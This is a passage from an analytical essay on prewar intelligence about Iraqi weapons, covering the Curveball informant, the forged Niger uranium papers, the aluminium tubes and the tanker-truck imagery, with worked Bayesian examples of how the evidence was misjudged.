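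Iraqi leaders also came to doubt that honesty would be rewarded. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. In 1998, shortly before the inspectors left, he assured his advisers that Iraq had no hidden weapons, "not even one screw".

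*Sanctions with Inspectors* argues from this that Braut-Hegghammer puts too much of the blame on Iraqi mismanagement. A threat persuades a government to comply only if the government believes compliance will end the punishment, and the United States gave Iraq little reason to believe that. The two explanations fit together fairly well. Kamil's 1991 decisions made Iraq's later statements hard to believe, and American policy made the leadership less willing to correct them.

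Saddam also had less control over his officials than outsiders assumed. In early 2003 the head of Iraq's monitoring directorate spent hours pleading with his staff to cooperate with inspectors, and some still refused. Other Iraqis had kept valuable documents, including centrifuge designs, sometimes in their gardens, because they hoped to profit from them or expected the regime to fall. Some of Saddam's senior officials did not believe him when he said Iraq had no weapons. Saddam and others repeatedly asked whether any programmes were active. Braut-Hegghammer thinks he was worried about scientists he could not supervise, though the questions could suggest that he wanted such programmes. Around 2000, some scientists proposed new weapons work, and their superiors refused because it would breach UN resolutions.

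Even honest efforts could look like concealment. In early 2002 the Iraqi government considered publishing its old weapons declarations in newspapers. Officials objected that this would expose former suppliers, break non-proliferation rules and reveal details of Iraq's missiles. None said it would give away an active programme. When Iraq wrote its new declaration the following winter, it left out some previously declared information for fear of giving the United States a pretext for war. It also ordered officials not to mention nerve gas in any communication. Iraq had no nerve gas, but outsiders took such precautions as attempts to remove evidence.

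Whether Iraq could have been more convincing is disputed. Blix pointed to South Africa, which cooperated fully with the IAEA for two years and convinced the world that it had given up its nuclear weapons. Iraq began to cooperate more actively at the end of January 2003. In February it gave UNMOVIC the names of people involved in the 1991 destruction, and by early March it was digging up bombs at a disposal site. But it did not have two years, and no excavation could show how many weapons it had made. *Sanctions with Inspectors* concludes that by then nothing Saddam did could have prevented the invasion. It quotes the journalist Steve Coll, who called American diplomacy of the period "a test designed for Saddam to fail".

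### Doubt as a deterrent

Another explanation is that Saddam wanted his enemies to think he might still have the weapons. Woods, Lacey and Williamson, who studied the regime after the invasion, reported that he once told his inner circle that Iraq had none, but then refused to remove the world's doubts because he thought the truth would encourage an attack. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) cites this episode and uses game theory to show when such a policy can make sense.

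In one model, a small power chooses whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail, and then whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. A big power then decides whether to attack. Some big powers would attack only if they thought the small power was unarmed, so a country that must reveal it is unarmed has a strong reason to arm. If it can refuse inspections, doubt about its weapons gives it some protection without spending anything, and it may not try to build them. Both countries can then be better off than under full disclosure. A country that does have weapons may also keep quiet, because showing them could suggest that its leader is dangerous enough to share them with terrorists.

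With the model's payoffs, the big power attacks an opponent whose weapons are in doubt when

a > p × (c − d)

Here *a* is what the attacker gains from attacking, before counting any weapons, and *p* is the probability that the small power is armed. *c* is the extra loss from fighting an armed opponent, and *d* is the expected harm from leaving that opponent alone.

Some invented figures show why doubt was risky for Iraq. Suppose Iran gains 2 from attacking, with *c* at 10 and *d* at 4. Iran will attack only if it thinks the chance that Iraq is armed is below one in three. Suppose also that the United States would rather not fight an unarmed Iraq, so its gain is −2, but it fears that Iraqi weapons might reach terrorists, which raises *d* to 14. With *c* still at 10, it will attack if it thinks the chance is above one half. If both countries put the chance at 80 per cent, Iran stays away and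 the United States invades. The model has only one possible attacker, but Saddam had to think about several.

The captured records give this explanation limited support. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds "no new evidence" in them that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran, Israel or rebels at home. In the recorded meetings, he and his advisers mostly discuss ending sanctions and being punished for past programmes. The model also fits 2003 badly, because its small power creates doubt by refusing inspections. Iraq had admitted the inspectors and was truthfully telling them that it had no such weapons, though it could not prove this even to inspectors who made no mistakes. Fear of Iran may have made Saddam reluctant to advertise his weakness, but fear of punishment explains more of what Iraq did.

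Either motive would have given an unarmed Iraq reasons to obstruct inspectors, which makes the obstruction weaker evidence that Iraq was armed. Suppose an analyst put the chance that Iraq was armed at 80 per cent, and thought an armed Iraq would obstruct inspectors 95 per cent of the time and an unarmed Iraq only 10 per cent. Seeing obstruction would raise the analyst's estimate to 97 per cent. If the analyst thought an unarmed Iraq would obstruct inspectors 80 per cent of the time, the estimate would rise only to 83 per cent.

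People considered both motives at the time. In October 1991 the CIA examined whether Iraq was defying the UN because it feared exposing its past conduct, and judged that Iraq almost certainly cared more about keeping its options open. Braut-Hegghammer finds that judgment sensible for 1991 but says that nobody seriously revisited it. In 1992 UN inspectors privately suggested to Washington and London that Iraq did not want to look disarmed in front of Iran.

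## Checking sources: Curveball, a known fabricator and the forged Niger papers

Curveball, the main source on the alleged mobile biological weapons plants, was living in Germany, and no American questioned him about them until a year after the invasion. US agencies had several chances before the war to find out that he was lying, but other informants seemed to support his story.

### From a refugee centre to Washington

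Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi flew to Munich in November 1999 and applied for asylum, saying that he had embezzled government money and faced prison in Iraq. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, which drew on interviews with about 30 current and former officials, he changed his story at a refugee centre near Nuremberg and said he had led a team that equipped trucks to produce germs for weapons. The BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001, and the DIA codenamed him Curveball.

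Curveball said that in 1997 he had helped assemble one truck-mounted plant at Djerf al-Nadaf, a group of warehouses ten miles south-east of Baghdad. He knew about the other sites only secondhand. Even so, the NIE cited him for the claim that Iraq had built seven mobile plants and that one had begun production as early as 1997.

Curveball's account was translated and summarised more than once before it reached Washington. He spoke Arabic, some English and later some German. BND officers summarised the interviews in German, and a DIA team in Munich translated the summaries into English and condensed them again. At the CIA, artists turned his rough sketches into detailed drawings for the analysts.

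The Defense HUMINT Service, the DIA branch that handles human sources, sent out almost 100 of Curveball's reports on mobile plants. Its officials told the Robb-Silberman commission that it was only a "conduit", and that a source counted as validated if analysts found his information credible. The commission's *Case Study* rejects this view, noting that the CIA routinely tries to check even sources it cannot meet. Analysts can judge whether a story is consistent and technically possible, but somebody also has to find out whether the source held the job he describes and why he is talking. No American did that for Curveball before the war.

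### The early warnings

In May 2000 the BND let one American, a Defense Department doctor on loan to the CIA, see Curveball. The doctor came to take blood, because Curveball was supposed to have been present at an accident with biological agents that killed several co-workers. The tests were inconclusive. The BND had told the Americans that Curveball spoke no English and would not meet them, so it introduced the doctor as a German. The doctor noticed that Curveball had a bad hangover and worried that he was an alcoholic. He also heard Curveball speak excellent English, which was the more useful clue because it showed that at least one of the BND's reasons for refusing access was false.

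By early 2001 the CIA was receiving messages that the BND found Curveball "out of control" and could not locate him. That year two foreign services compared his description of Djerf al-Nadaf with satellite images, which showed a wall across the path he said the trucks used. In April 2002 another service, which the Los Angeles Times identifies as Britain's MI6, told the CIA it was inclined to believe much of his reporting. But it doubted that he was wholly reliable and thought some of his behaviour was typical of people who make up intelligence.

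Analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's centre for weapons analysis, knew about all of these warnings, but most analysts elsewhere did not. In its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), the Senate's intelligence committee found that the CIA's operations directorate, which handles spies and informants, had not sent other agencies the cables about his reliability.

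The commissioners thought the early signs suggested an unstable man more than a dishonest one. That is a fair reading of the hangover and the disappearances, but the wall contradicted his story. Analysts discounted the wall because they could not reconcile it with the rest of his account, which they found plausible.

### What his details could prove

Analysts had reasons to trust Curveball. He gave dimensions, temperature ranges and diagrams, and American contractors confirmed the design would work. Buildings stood where he said they did. UN inspectors had also found handwritten Iraqi notes from the 1990s about a mobile fermentation unit.

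All this showed that he knew some chemical engineering and some places in Iraq, and that somebody there had once thought about putting fermenters on vehicles. It did not show that he had worked on a weapons programme, or that there was one. A CIA analyst told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that finding the sites on satellite images had looked like corroboration, although the images showed no sign of the plants. Similarly, a man who claims to have cooked in a famous restaurant may describe its dining room correctly and offer a good recipe for its best-known dish, but so could any former customer with a cookbook.

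Some invented figures show how little such details add. Suppose an analyst thinks Curveball was equally likely to be honest or a former employee making things up. She checks ten separate details, and would expect each to be correct 99 per cent of the time if he was honest and 90 per cent if he was not. Each correct detail has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, so ten of them raise her estimate that he was honest from 50 per cent to only 72. Then she learns about the wall, a kind of contradiction she would expect 5 per cent of the time from an honest witness and 50 per cent from a dishonest one. That gives a ratio of 0.1, and her estimate falls to 21 per cent.

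The story also matched what analysts already believed. UN inspectors had suspected mobile plants since the early 1990s. In 1994, on a tip from Israeli intelligence, they stopped trucks in Baghdad marked "Tip Top Ice Cream", but the trucks were carrying ice cream. A biological weapons analyst at INR told the Senate committee that reports of mobile plants appealed to his colleagues because they expected such programmes to move from large fixed plants to small mobile ones. He called this "kind of like a built-in bias".

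### Sources that seemed to agree

The NIE attributed its claim about mobile plants to multiple sources. Besides Curveball, there were three, each of whom provided a single report. One, also an Iraqi asylum seeker, said in June 2001 that Iraq had biological weapons facilities on trailers at an armaments factory, but he withdrew the claim in October 2003. Another described fermenters on trucks and railway cars.

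The third man had been a major in Iraqi intelligence. The Iraqi National Congress (INC), an exile group that wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam, introduced him to the DIA in February 2002. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the DIA officer who questioned him thought that somebody had coached him and that he had embellished much of what he said. But in its report, the DIA described him as "considered reliable" and noted that he had passed a lie-detector test. In May the DIA issued a notice that his information was unreliable and that some of it was pure fabrication.

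However, the DIA did not recall his report or attach the notice to it in the database, so analysts had to remember the notice and recognise which report it concerned. By July his claims were back in finished intelligence. They went into the NIE in October and into Powell's UN speech the following February, although a Defense HUMINT official who knew of the notice attended the meetings held to check the speech. He told the commissioners he had not realised the information came from this man.

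Even if the major had been honest, his account would have given Curveball little support. He described mobile research laboratories, said he did not know exactly what the research was, and did not mention production.

Several sources are much stronger evidence than one only if they learned what they know separately. Suppose each of four reports has a likelihood ratio of 3. Together they should raise an analyst's confidence in a claim from 50 per cent to 99 per cent if they are independent, but only to 75 per cent if all four sources picked up the same rumour. A report from a known fabricator should not change her confidence.

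German and American intelligence also relied partly on each other's confidence in Curveball's reporting, and neither had confirmed that the plants existed. BND officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans had repeatedly assured them that there were three or four other sources. John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, recalled in an April 2005 statement that four services had met in 2001 and judged the reporting credible. He had also assumed that the Germans trusted it, because they had let the CIA cite it publicly.

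The INR analyst told the Senate committee that, without Curveball, analysts could honestly have said only that Iraq had a motive for a mobile programme and was trying to buy parts that would support one.

Many people later suspected the INC of inventing Curveball too. He had a brother who had worked as a bodyguard for the INC's leader, Ahmad Chalabi. But the CIA's investigations found no evidence that the INC had directed him.

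### The dispute of December 2002

In the autumn of 2002 Tyler Drumheller, who ran CIA operations in Europe, asked the BND's representative in Washington over lunch whether the CIA could talk to Curveball. By Drumheller's account, the German advised against it because Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a breakdown and might be a fabricator. He added that his service would deny this officially to avoid embarrassment. Drumheller passed the warning to his superiors, his staff and WINPAC, but thought it "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had other evidence.

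The CIA formally asked for access to Curveball again on 18 December. Before the BND replied, McLaughlin's executive assistant called a meeting to settle how far to trust him. On 20 December the BND refused access, but it agreed to public use of the information if the Americans protected the source.

*The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) names Drumheller's deputy for the region as Margaret Henoch, who argued that the CIA should not rely on Curveball. She said that nobody had vetted him, that his stories had improved while he needed help to settle in Germany, and that he had become less useful once he had it. She thought the supposed confirmation showed only that he had visited certain places, and that he could have found some of the other details in public sources. The WINPAC analyst replied that the reporting was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. According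 to one participant, when the analyst said she had confirmed many details on the internet, Henoch answered that Curveball had got them there too.

The analyst won, and in a draft summary the next day the executive assistant wrote that US agencies had found Curveball credible "after an exhaustive review". He mentioned only near the end that the Germans might be lowering their own opinion of Curveball.

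The analysts had several advantages. The executive assistant regarded the WINPAC analyst as the "master" of the case. Henoch recalled that James Pavitt, the head of the operations directorate, told her she was not qualified to judge Curveball and should leave that to the analysts. Pavitt did not remember the conversation but agreed with the principle. Prados adds that WINPAC had already used Curveball's reports in the NIE, so it had a stake in defending them.

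WINPAC also had evidence only that somebody could build such plants, while Henoch was asking whether Curveball had ever worked on one. Without access to him, she could not prove that he had not. The CIA kept using him because she lacked proof, though that uncertainty should have led it to stop.

### Who was told

Drumheller says he raised the problem with the CIA's leaders before Powell's speech. Tenet and McLaughlin deny it. Readers can compare their accounts using the commission's interviews and Prados's review of the former officials' memoirs.

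| Occasion | Drumheller's account | The other account | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch, autumn 2002 | The BND officer said Curveball might be a fabricator. | Tenet's memoir: the officer later denied this, and recalled saying only that Curveball was a single source nobody could verify. | None from a third person at the table. |
| Meeting, late January 2003 | He warned McLaughlin, who replied: "Oh my! I hope that's not true." | McLaughlin remembers no such meeting, and his calendar shows none. | Henoch and Pavitt remembered Drumheller telling them about it. |
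| Telephone call, 4 February 2003 | Around midnight he told Tenet that the German reporting had problems. Tenet said "yeah, yeah" and that he was exhausted. | Tenet says he called in the early evening, for a telephone number, and they did not discuss Curveball. | Both agree that there was a call. |

McLaughlin made a strong procedural argument that if a German officer had called the source a fabricator in early autumn, somebody should have written a formal notice and withdrawn the reports, perhaps before the NIE came out. Nobody did, and nobody objected during the briefings that followed. Tenet also complained that he never received the BND president's letter refusing access, which had gone to Drumheller's division.

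But some written warnings survive. On 27 January 2003 the CIA station in Germany reported that the BND had not been able to verify Curveball's information, and urged the "most serious consideration" before using it. On 4 February the doctor who had met him in 2000 objected by e-mail to using him as the "backbone" of the case for mobile plants. A task force official replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said, but that they owed somebody a sentence or two of warning if the doctor had real doubts. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector's Unreliability* reported no evidence that anyone gave that warning.

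The commissioners concluded that McLaughlin had heard doubts in some form, though perhaps not the details, and that criticism softened as it rose through the CIA and when people put it in writing. They found no evidence that anyone passed the doubts to Powell. The conclusion about McLaughlin is persuasive because it does not depend on Drumheller's memory. McLaughlin himself recalled that he asked the WINPAC analyst about Curveball in January or February and received strong assurances, though the analyst's own judgment was in dispute.

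### The German account

Five senior BND officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans had exaggerated what Curveball said. They said he never claimed to have made biological agents or to have seen anyone else make them, did not know which germs the trucks were for, and had only heard rumours of the fatal accident. They also said they had always warned that they could not confirm his information. August Hanning, who headed the BND at the time, said in 2011 that the Americans had promised not to use the information in Powell's speech, The Local reported.

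The message of 27 January supports the claim that the BND called the reports unverified. Hanning's memory of a promise is harder to reconcile with the BND's agreement in December that the reports could be used publicly. The BND had also refused the access that might have exposed Curveball, and had given a false reason. Lord Butler, who led the British review, told the newspaper that the BND's incomplete reports had misled Britain. Curveball had described making only a liquid slurry, but the British had assumed that the trucks could make weapons-grade agents such as anthrax spores.

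### How the story collapsed

UN inspectors reached Djerf al-Nadaf on 8 February 2003, three days after Powell's speech. One of them climbed through an opening in the wall of the locked warehouse, crossed a heap of corn and scraped samples from the floor and walls. Tests found no biological agents. The building had no garage doors where Curveball had said they were, and a solid six-foot wall surrounded most of it.

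After the invasion, a team led by a CIA analyst who had championed Curveball found the informant's personnel file. Curveball had been a trainee engineer, last in his class, and his employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the programme began. The supposed designers of the plants had never heard of him. In January 2004 the CIA obtained travel records showing that he had been outside Iraq when the fatal accident supposedly happened in 1998. The analyst pressed the CIA to admit the mistake, but a superior accused him of "making waves", and the analyst lost his post.

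The BND finally let the CIA question Curveball in March 2004. When CIA officers showed him satellite images of the wall, he could not or would not explain it. *Results of Direct CIA Contact with BND Source "Curveball"*, a CIA memorandum written after the interviews, concluded that he had invented his access to a mobile programme. It suggested that he might have built the story from his training, some design documents, and real people and organisations. The CIA could not rule out that someone had coached him. By May the CIA and the DIA had recalled all his reports.

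Curveball was slower to admit it. The Independent reported that in 2008 he denied having made the claims at all. In February 2011 he told the *Guardian* that he had lied to help bring down Saddam. DefenceTalk's *Defector admits fabricating crucial Iraq WMD intel report* adds that he had retracted his story once before, when the BND confronted him with a denial from his former boss, but that the BND continued to take him seriously. If so, the BND had carried out the most useful check and ignored the result.

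The CIA thought Curveball had lied to get asylum. That fits his behaviour better than his own explanation, that he lied to bring down Saddam, because he largely stopped cooperating in 2001, after Germany had granted him asylum but while Saddam was still in power.

### The Niger papers

The claim that Iraq was buying uranium in Africa also seemed better supported than it was. In late 2001 and early 2002, a single foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports about a sale of yellowcake, a uranium concentrate that needs further processing before it can be used in a reactor or a weapon. One report contained what was purportedly the exact text of an agreement between Iraq and Niger for 500 tons. INR called the first report "highly suspect", partly because a French consortium controlled Niger's uranium industry. The CIA, the DIA and the Department of Energy thought a deal was possible.

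After Cheney asked for more information, the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger in February 2002. A former prime minister told Wilson he knew of no such contract. But he said an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations" in 1999, which he had taken to mean uranium. Wilson's report made a sale seem less likely, but left open whether Iraq had asked to buy uranium.

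On 9 October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a set of documents about the supposed sale. The State Department passed them to CIA officers, who did not keep copies or forward them to headquarters. That month INR warned other agencies that the papers might not be genuine. WINPAC did not get copies until several months later. In January 2003 it was still citing the uranium reports to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff without mentioning the doubts.

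When the IAEA received the papers from the United States, it saw at once that they were forgeries. They had faulty letterheads, forged signatures and wrong titles for officials, and they cited an out-of-date law. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday, an error that anyone with the papers and a calendar could have found in October 2002. ElBaradei announced the forgery to the Security Council on 7 March 2003. The CIA agreed four days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. It also found that the three original reports were based on the same forged papers, and recalled them in April.

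The forgery had little effect on the estimate, because only the Department of Energy relied on the uranium claim when it judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Its public effect was larger. In his State of the Union address in January 2003, Bush said the British government had learned that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. In *Statement by George J. Tenet*, Tenet (2003) accepted responsibility for the CIA's approval of the speech and said the sentence should never have been in it.

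Britain did not withdraw its claim, which it said rested on separate intelligence. The Butler review judged the claim well founded. It accepted that Iraqi officials had visited Niger in 1999, that several sources had said the officials wanted uranium, and that Britain had not seen the forged papers when it made its assessment. It added that the evidence did not prove a purchase, and that Britain had not claimed one.

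Butler was right that a forged contract does not disprove an earlier approach. But he did not identify his sources, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were independent of one another or of the people behind the forgery. In June 2003 the CIA told Tenet that, without the false documents, it no longer had enough evidence to conclude that Iraq had sought uranium abroad. The Iraq Survey Group later found no evidence that Iraq had sought any abroad after 1991.

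## Judging dual-use equipment: the aluminium tubes, the tanker trucks and the trailers

Most US agencies based their nuclear case mainly on aluminium tubes, which analysts could measure and test without trusting an informant. The tubes were dual-use, meaning they had both an ordinary use and a possible use in a forbidden programme. The Robb-Silberman commission's *Case Study* calls the question of which use the tubes were for largely technical, and says the critical facts were "known or knowable".

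### What a gas centrifuge does

A uranium bomb needs a high concentration of uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, a slightly heavier isotope. A gas centrifuge separates the two by spinning uranium gas in a rotor, a thin-walled upright cylinder that turns tens of thousands of times a minute. The heavier molecules move outward, which leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235, and pipes carry this gas to the next machine. Each machine separates very little, so engineers connect hundreds or thousands of them in a cascade. The rotor must be light, strong and precisely balanced, or it will break apart.

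### The tubes and the rocket

Iraq wanted tubes 81 mm across, with walls 3.3 mm thick, made of a strong aluminium alloy called 7075-T6. US agencies obtained samples after officials overseas seized a shipment in 2001. An account in National Review puts the order at 60,000 tubes and says an Iraqi agent tried to get them released by claiming they were for racing-car parts in Lebanon. The story was suspicious, but UN sanctions barred Iraq from buying the tubes for any purpose, so a buyer who wanted them for rockets would also have had a reason to lie.

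The CIA concluded that the tubes "have little use other than for a uranium enrichment program", according to Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*, which draws on the Senate committee's 2004 report. But the body of Iraq's Nasser 81, a rocket that troops fired from the ground in barrages, was a tube of the same alloy with exactly the same dimensions. Iraq had told the IAEA in 1996 that it used this alloy in the rocket. Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries also made rockets from the alloy. In January 2003 The Washington Post (2003) reported that the new tubes carried an inscription that included the word "rocket".

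In September 2002 the National Ground Intelligence Center, the Army's specialists in conventional weapons, judged it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rocket motor cases, which made the CIA more confident that they were not for rockets. The center's analysts thought the walls were too thick and the tolerances (the permitted variations in size) too tight. But its two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81, which the Department of Energy had published in August 2001. The center also did not know what tolerances that rocket or comparable American rockets required. It later told the Senate committee that lightweight rockets of this type typically use 7075-T6 aluminium.

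The CIA could have checked for itself by obtaining the exact specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket from which Iraq had copied the Nasser 81. A CIA officer suggested doing so, but in early September 2002 the agency refused because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. Neither the CIA nor the DIA obtained the specifications until well after the invasion.

Analysts also misread the price. The NIE reported that Iraq had paid up to $17.50 for each tube, and treated this as a high price that showed how important the purchase was. When the Department of Energy asked an American manufacturer to price tubes without the tight tolerances, the manufacturer quoted $19.27 each.

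### Whether the tubes suited centrifuges

The commissioners thought the evidence on this question was more evenly balanced. The CIA asked the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory to test the tubes. Oak Ridge found that centrifuges with rotors of this diameter could enrich uranium, but not well. Iraq's prototype from before the 1991 war, which had carbon-fibre rotors and was built with German help, could separate four to five times as much. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the weaker centrifuges to make enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year.

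Iraq was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, which could have enriched enough uranium for eight to ten bombs a year. The Department of Energy pointed out that no country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run that many. It also argued that the tubes' walls were too thick for rotors, and that Iraq would more likely return to the better design it had developed with German help.

The CIA replied that the tubes resembled two old centrifuge designs, by the American physicist Jesse Beams and the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe. But the CIA read a published description of Zippe's machine as allowing walls of 1.0 to 2.8 mm, thinner than those of the tubes. Iraq had worked on a Beams machine with walls of more than 3 mm, but Beams had never got his design beyond a pilot plant.

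The CIA's best argument was that Iraq would build what it could, even if the design was poor. Old designs with aluminium rotors were the only ones Iraq had built without extensive foreign help. This is a reasonable point about a country under sanctions, and it could explain why Iraq would settle for 14,000 inefficient machines, but not why it wanted enough tubes for 100,000. An army that fires rockets in barrages can easily use that many tubes, and in 1996 Iraq had declared a stock of more than 65,000 similar ones.

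The two sides also disagreed about the tolerances. The CIA and the DIA argued that rockets did not need such precise tubes. The Department of Energy answered that centrifuges normally needed even more precise ones. Iraq would have had to modify the tubes heavily to make rotors, so it would have gained little by demanding such precise dimensions at the start. The department added that inexperienced engineers copying a foreign design often ask for more precision than they need.

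Tests of the tubes' strength made the dispute worse. A CIA contractor spun one at 60,000 revolutions a minute, and the NIE cited this as a rough indication that the tubes were suitable, with faster tests to follow. The stress on a rotor rises with the square of its speed, so it is two and a quarter times as great at 90,000 revolutions a minute as at 60,000. Further tests in January 2003 at first suggested that the tubes were too weak. The CIA objected that the contractors had not distinguished failures of the tubes from failures of the equipment. The contractors sent corrected data, which the CIA took as proof that the tubes could withstand 90,000 revolutions. The Department of Energy disagreed. Even a flawless test could have shown only that the tubes would work as rotors, and every agency already accepted that this was possible.

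### What the Iraq Survey Group found awkward

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group concluded that the rocket programme best explained the tubes. It traced most of the tight specifications to a committee Iraq set up in 2000 to make the rocket more accurate. The committee wanted rockets of more uniform weight, so it allowed the mass of each body to vary by only 30 grams, down from 150 in a 1997 drawing.

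But some of the evidence suggested that the rocket did not need such exact tubes.

| Tube for an 81 mm rocket | Permitted outer diameter | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Italian original | 81.0 to 81.4 mm | 0.4 mm |
| German tubes that Iraq bought in the late 1980s | 80.8 to 81.2 mm | 0.4 mm |
| Iraqi drawing, 1997 | 80.8 to 81.2 mm | 0.4 mm |
| Iraqi requirement for imports after 2000 | 80.9 to 81.0 mm | 0.1 mm |
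| Tubes made in Iraq, 2003 | 80.9 to 81.2 mm | 0.3 mm |

The committee's chairman said one of its aims was to return to the Italian design, but the limits it set were much tighter than the Italian ones. In late 2002 Iraq successfully flew rockets with bodies it had made itself, and in January 2003 its army approved the looser specification. Yet Iraq was still negotiating with a Syrian company for the more exact tubes when the war began. Iraqi officials had wrongly told the IAEA that their old German tubes met the new standard. Some of the rocket's engineers wanted to replace it with a 107 mm model that was easier to make.

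The Iraq Survey Group blamed much of this on bureaucracy and fear. Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, who ran Iraq's military industries, demanded quick results, and some engineers reportedly tightened specifications just to look effective. The lead production engineer asked for walls twice as even as the rocket required. He risked having to repay the cost or going to prison if the army rejected a large batch of his tubes.

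Such explanations come partly from officials with reasons to deny a nuclear programme, and they did not agree on every point. But the awkward facts mostly show that Iraq was buying better tubes than its rockets needed, and are little evidence that it wanted them for centrifuges. Iraq also already had 500 tons of 120 mm shafts in the same alloy. It could have made them into wider tubes, better suited to centrifuges, but was using them to make rocket bodies. Mahdi al-Ubaydi, who had led the centrifuge programme before 1991, said he would have hesitated "a million times" before trying to resize the centrifuge design his team knew.

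### "Could be used for" and "is meant for"

Every agency agreed that Iraq could turn the tubes into centrifuge parts, and the CIA stressed this agreement when it briefed senior policymakers. According to the commissioners, the agreement led many CIA and DIA analysts to think the tubes were evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. But the agencies agreed only about what the tubes could do, and disagreed about what Iraq meant to do with them. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee treated these as separate questions. It judged that the tubes would suit a centrifuge after some changes, but noted that it had no definitive intelligence that they were meant for one.

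If a window cleaner buys a ladder, his neighbours learn almost nothing about whether he is also a burglar, because he would have bought it anyway. Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes were similar, because it had a rocket programme that used such tubes whether or not it also had a secret centrifuge programme.

Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a secret centrifuge programme at 30 per cent. She thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Iraq will order these tubes for rockets over the next few years. A centrifuge programme, if there is one, adds a separate 10 per cent chance of an order for the same tubes. The probability of seeing at least one order is then:

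with a centrifuge programme: 1 − (0.4 × 0.9) = 0.64

without one: 0.60

The likelihood ratio is 0.64 divided by 0.60, or about 1.07. When the order arrives, her estimate rises from 30 per cent to 31.

Suppose the Army's specialists then tell her the tubes are very unlikely to be for rockets, and she cuts the chance of a rocket order to 2 per cent. The two probabilities become about 0.12 and 0.02, their ratio rises to 5.9, and the same order lifts her estimate to 72 per cent. Her beliefs about centrifuges haven't changed, so the difference comes entirely from the mistake about rockets. The missing dimensions of the Nasser 81 therefore mattered as much as anything the centrifuge experts disputed.

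The Department of Energy made a similar mistake with Iraq's other purchases. It thought the tubes were for rockets, but it still judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly because Iraq was trying to buy magnets and balancing machines. Both are useful for centrifuges, but the department conceded it had no evidence linking the magnets to a nuclear programme. The two sources on the magnets had said the magnets were probably for missiles. The NIE added that many workers at the planned magnet factory came from the old centrifuge programme, but they had worked on a different method of enrichment.

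Some of Iraq's dual-use work did bring it closer to a nuclear capability. In 2001 and 2002 its military industries ran a carbon-fibre project to make missile combustion chambers. The Iraq Survey Group found no link to enrichment, but judged that the project would have taught Iraq skills it could later use in centrifuges. An accurate assessment would have reported both findings, because a capability can matter even when nobody yet plans to use it.

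### Tanker trucks seen from above

Satellite images were the main evidence for the claim that Iraq was again making chemical weapons. From March 2002, analysts saw trucks moving material to and from ammunition depots at about 11 sites. Some were "Samarra-type" tankers, a distinctive model that had regularly accompanied chemical weapons in the late 1980s and during the 1991 war. Analysts also noticed unusual security, and at one site somebody had scraped the topsoil, perhaps to remove traces of chemicals.

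The analysts drew three conclusions, each based on the one before. They took the tankers as a sign of chemical weapons. Because there were many shipments, they inferred that Iraq had already issued the weapons to its forces. From that, they concluded that Iraq must have restarted production within the past year. If each conclusion had an 80 per cent chance of being right, given that the one before it was right, the chance that all three were right would be only about 51 per cent. The commissioners criticised the analysts for not carrying the uncertainty of each step forward to the next.

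The first step was also weak, because tankers of this kind could carry water or stand by in case of fire, and a depot full of ordinary ammunition needs both. After the war, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite images, re-examined Al Musayyib, one of the two sites thought to show the strongest signs of chemical weapons. Using ground inspections and interviews with former commanders, it concluded that the activity was conventional maintenance and supply work. The Iraq Survey Group searched both sites in depth and found no chemical munitions.

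Analysts also thought the activity was increasing, but much of the apparent increase may have come from the United States taking more photographs. Until 2000, American satellites had concentrated on supporting air patrols over Iraq. Coverage of suspected weapons sites more than doubled in 2001 and 2002, and the United States expanded it again in March 2002, when analysts began to notice the shipments. Many of the analysts did not know about the change. Al Musayyib had not been a regular target before then, so they had no earlier record to compare with the new images.

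Suppose tankers visit a depot on one day in ten. If a satellite photographs the depot on 10 days one year and 60 days the next, analysts will see tankers about once in the first year and about six times in the second, though nothing at the depot has changed. The analysts should have compared the share of images that showed tankers in each period, using only sites that the satellites had watched in both.

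Analysts were also too quick to suspect factories. The NIE treated Iraq's growing capacity to make chlorine as a probable sign of weapons work, on the grounds that permitted imports already met civilian needs. The Iraq Survey Group found a nationwide chlorine shortage and plants so corroded that they could only make chlorine dissolved in water.

An informant said that a castor-oil factory could help to make sarin, a nerve agent. The analysts knew that castor beans contain a different poison, ricin, so they took him to mean that the factory could make both. There was some reason to worry about ricin. According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Bulk BW Agents*, UN inspectors had shown that active ricin could be recovered from the waste of an Iraqi castor-oil plant. But the informant's error was a reason to trust him less, and the analysts instead corrected it in a way that made the factory seem more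 alarming.

### The trailers captured in 2003

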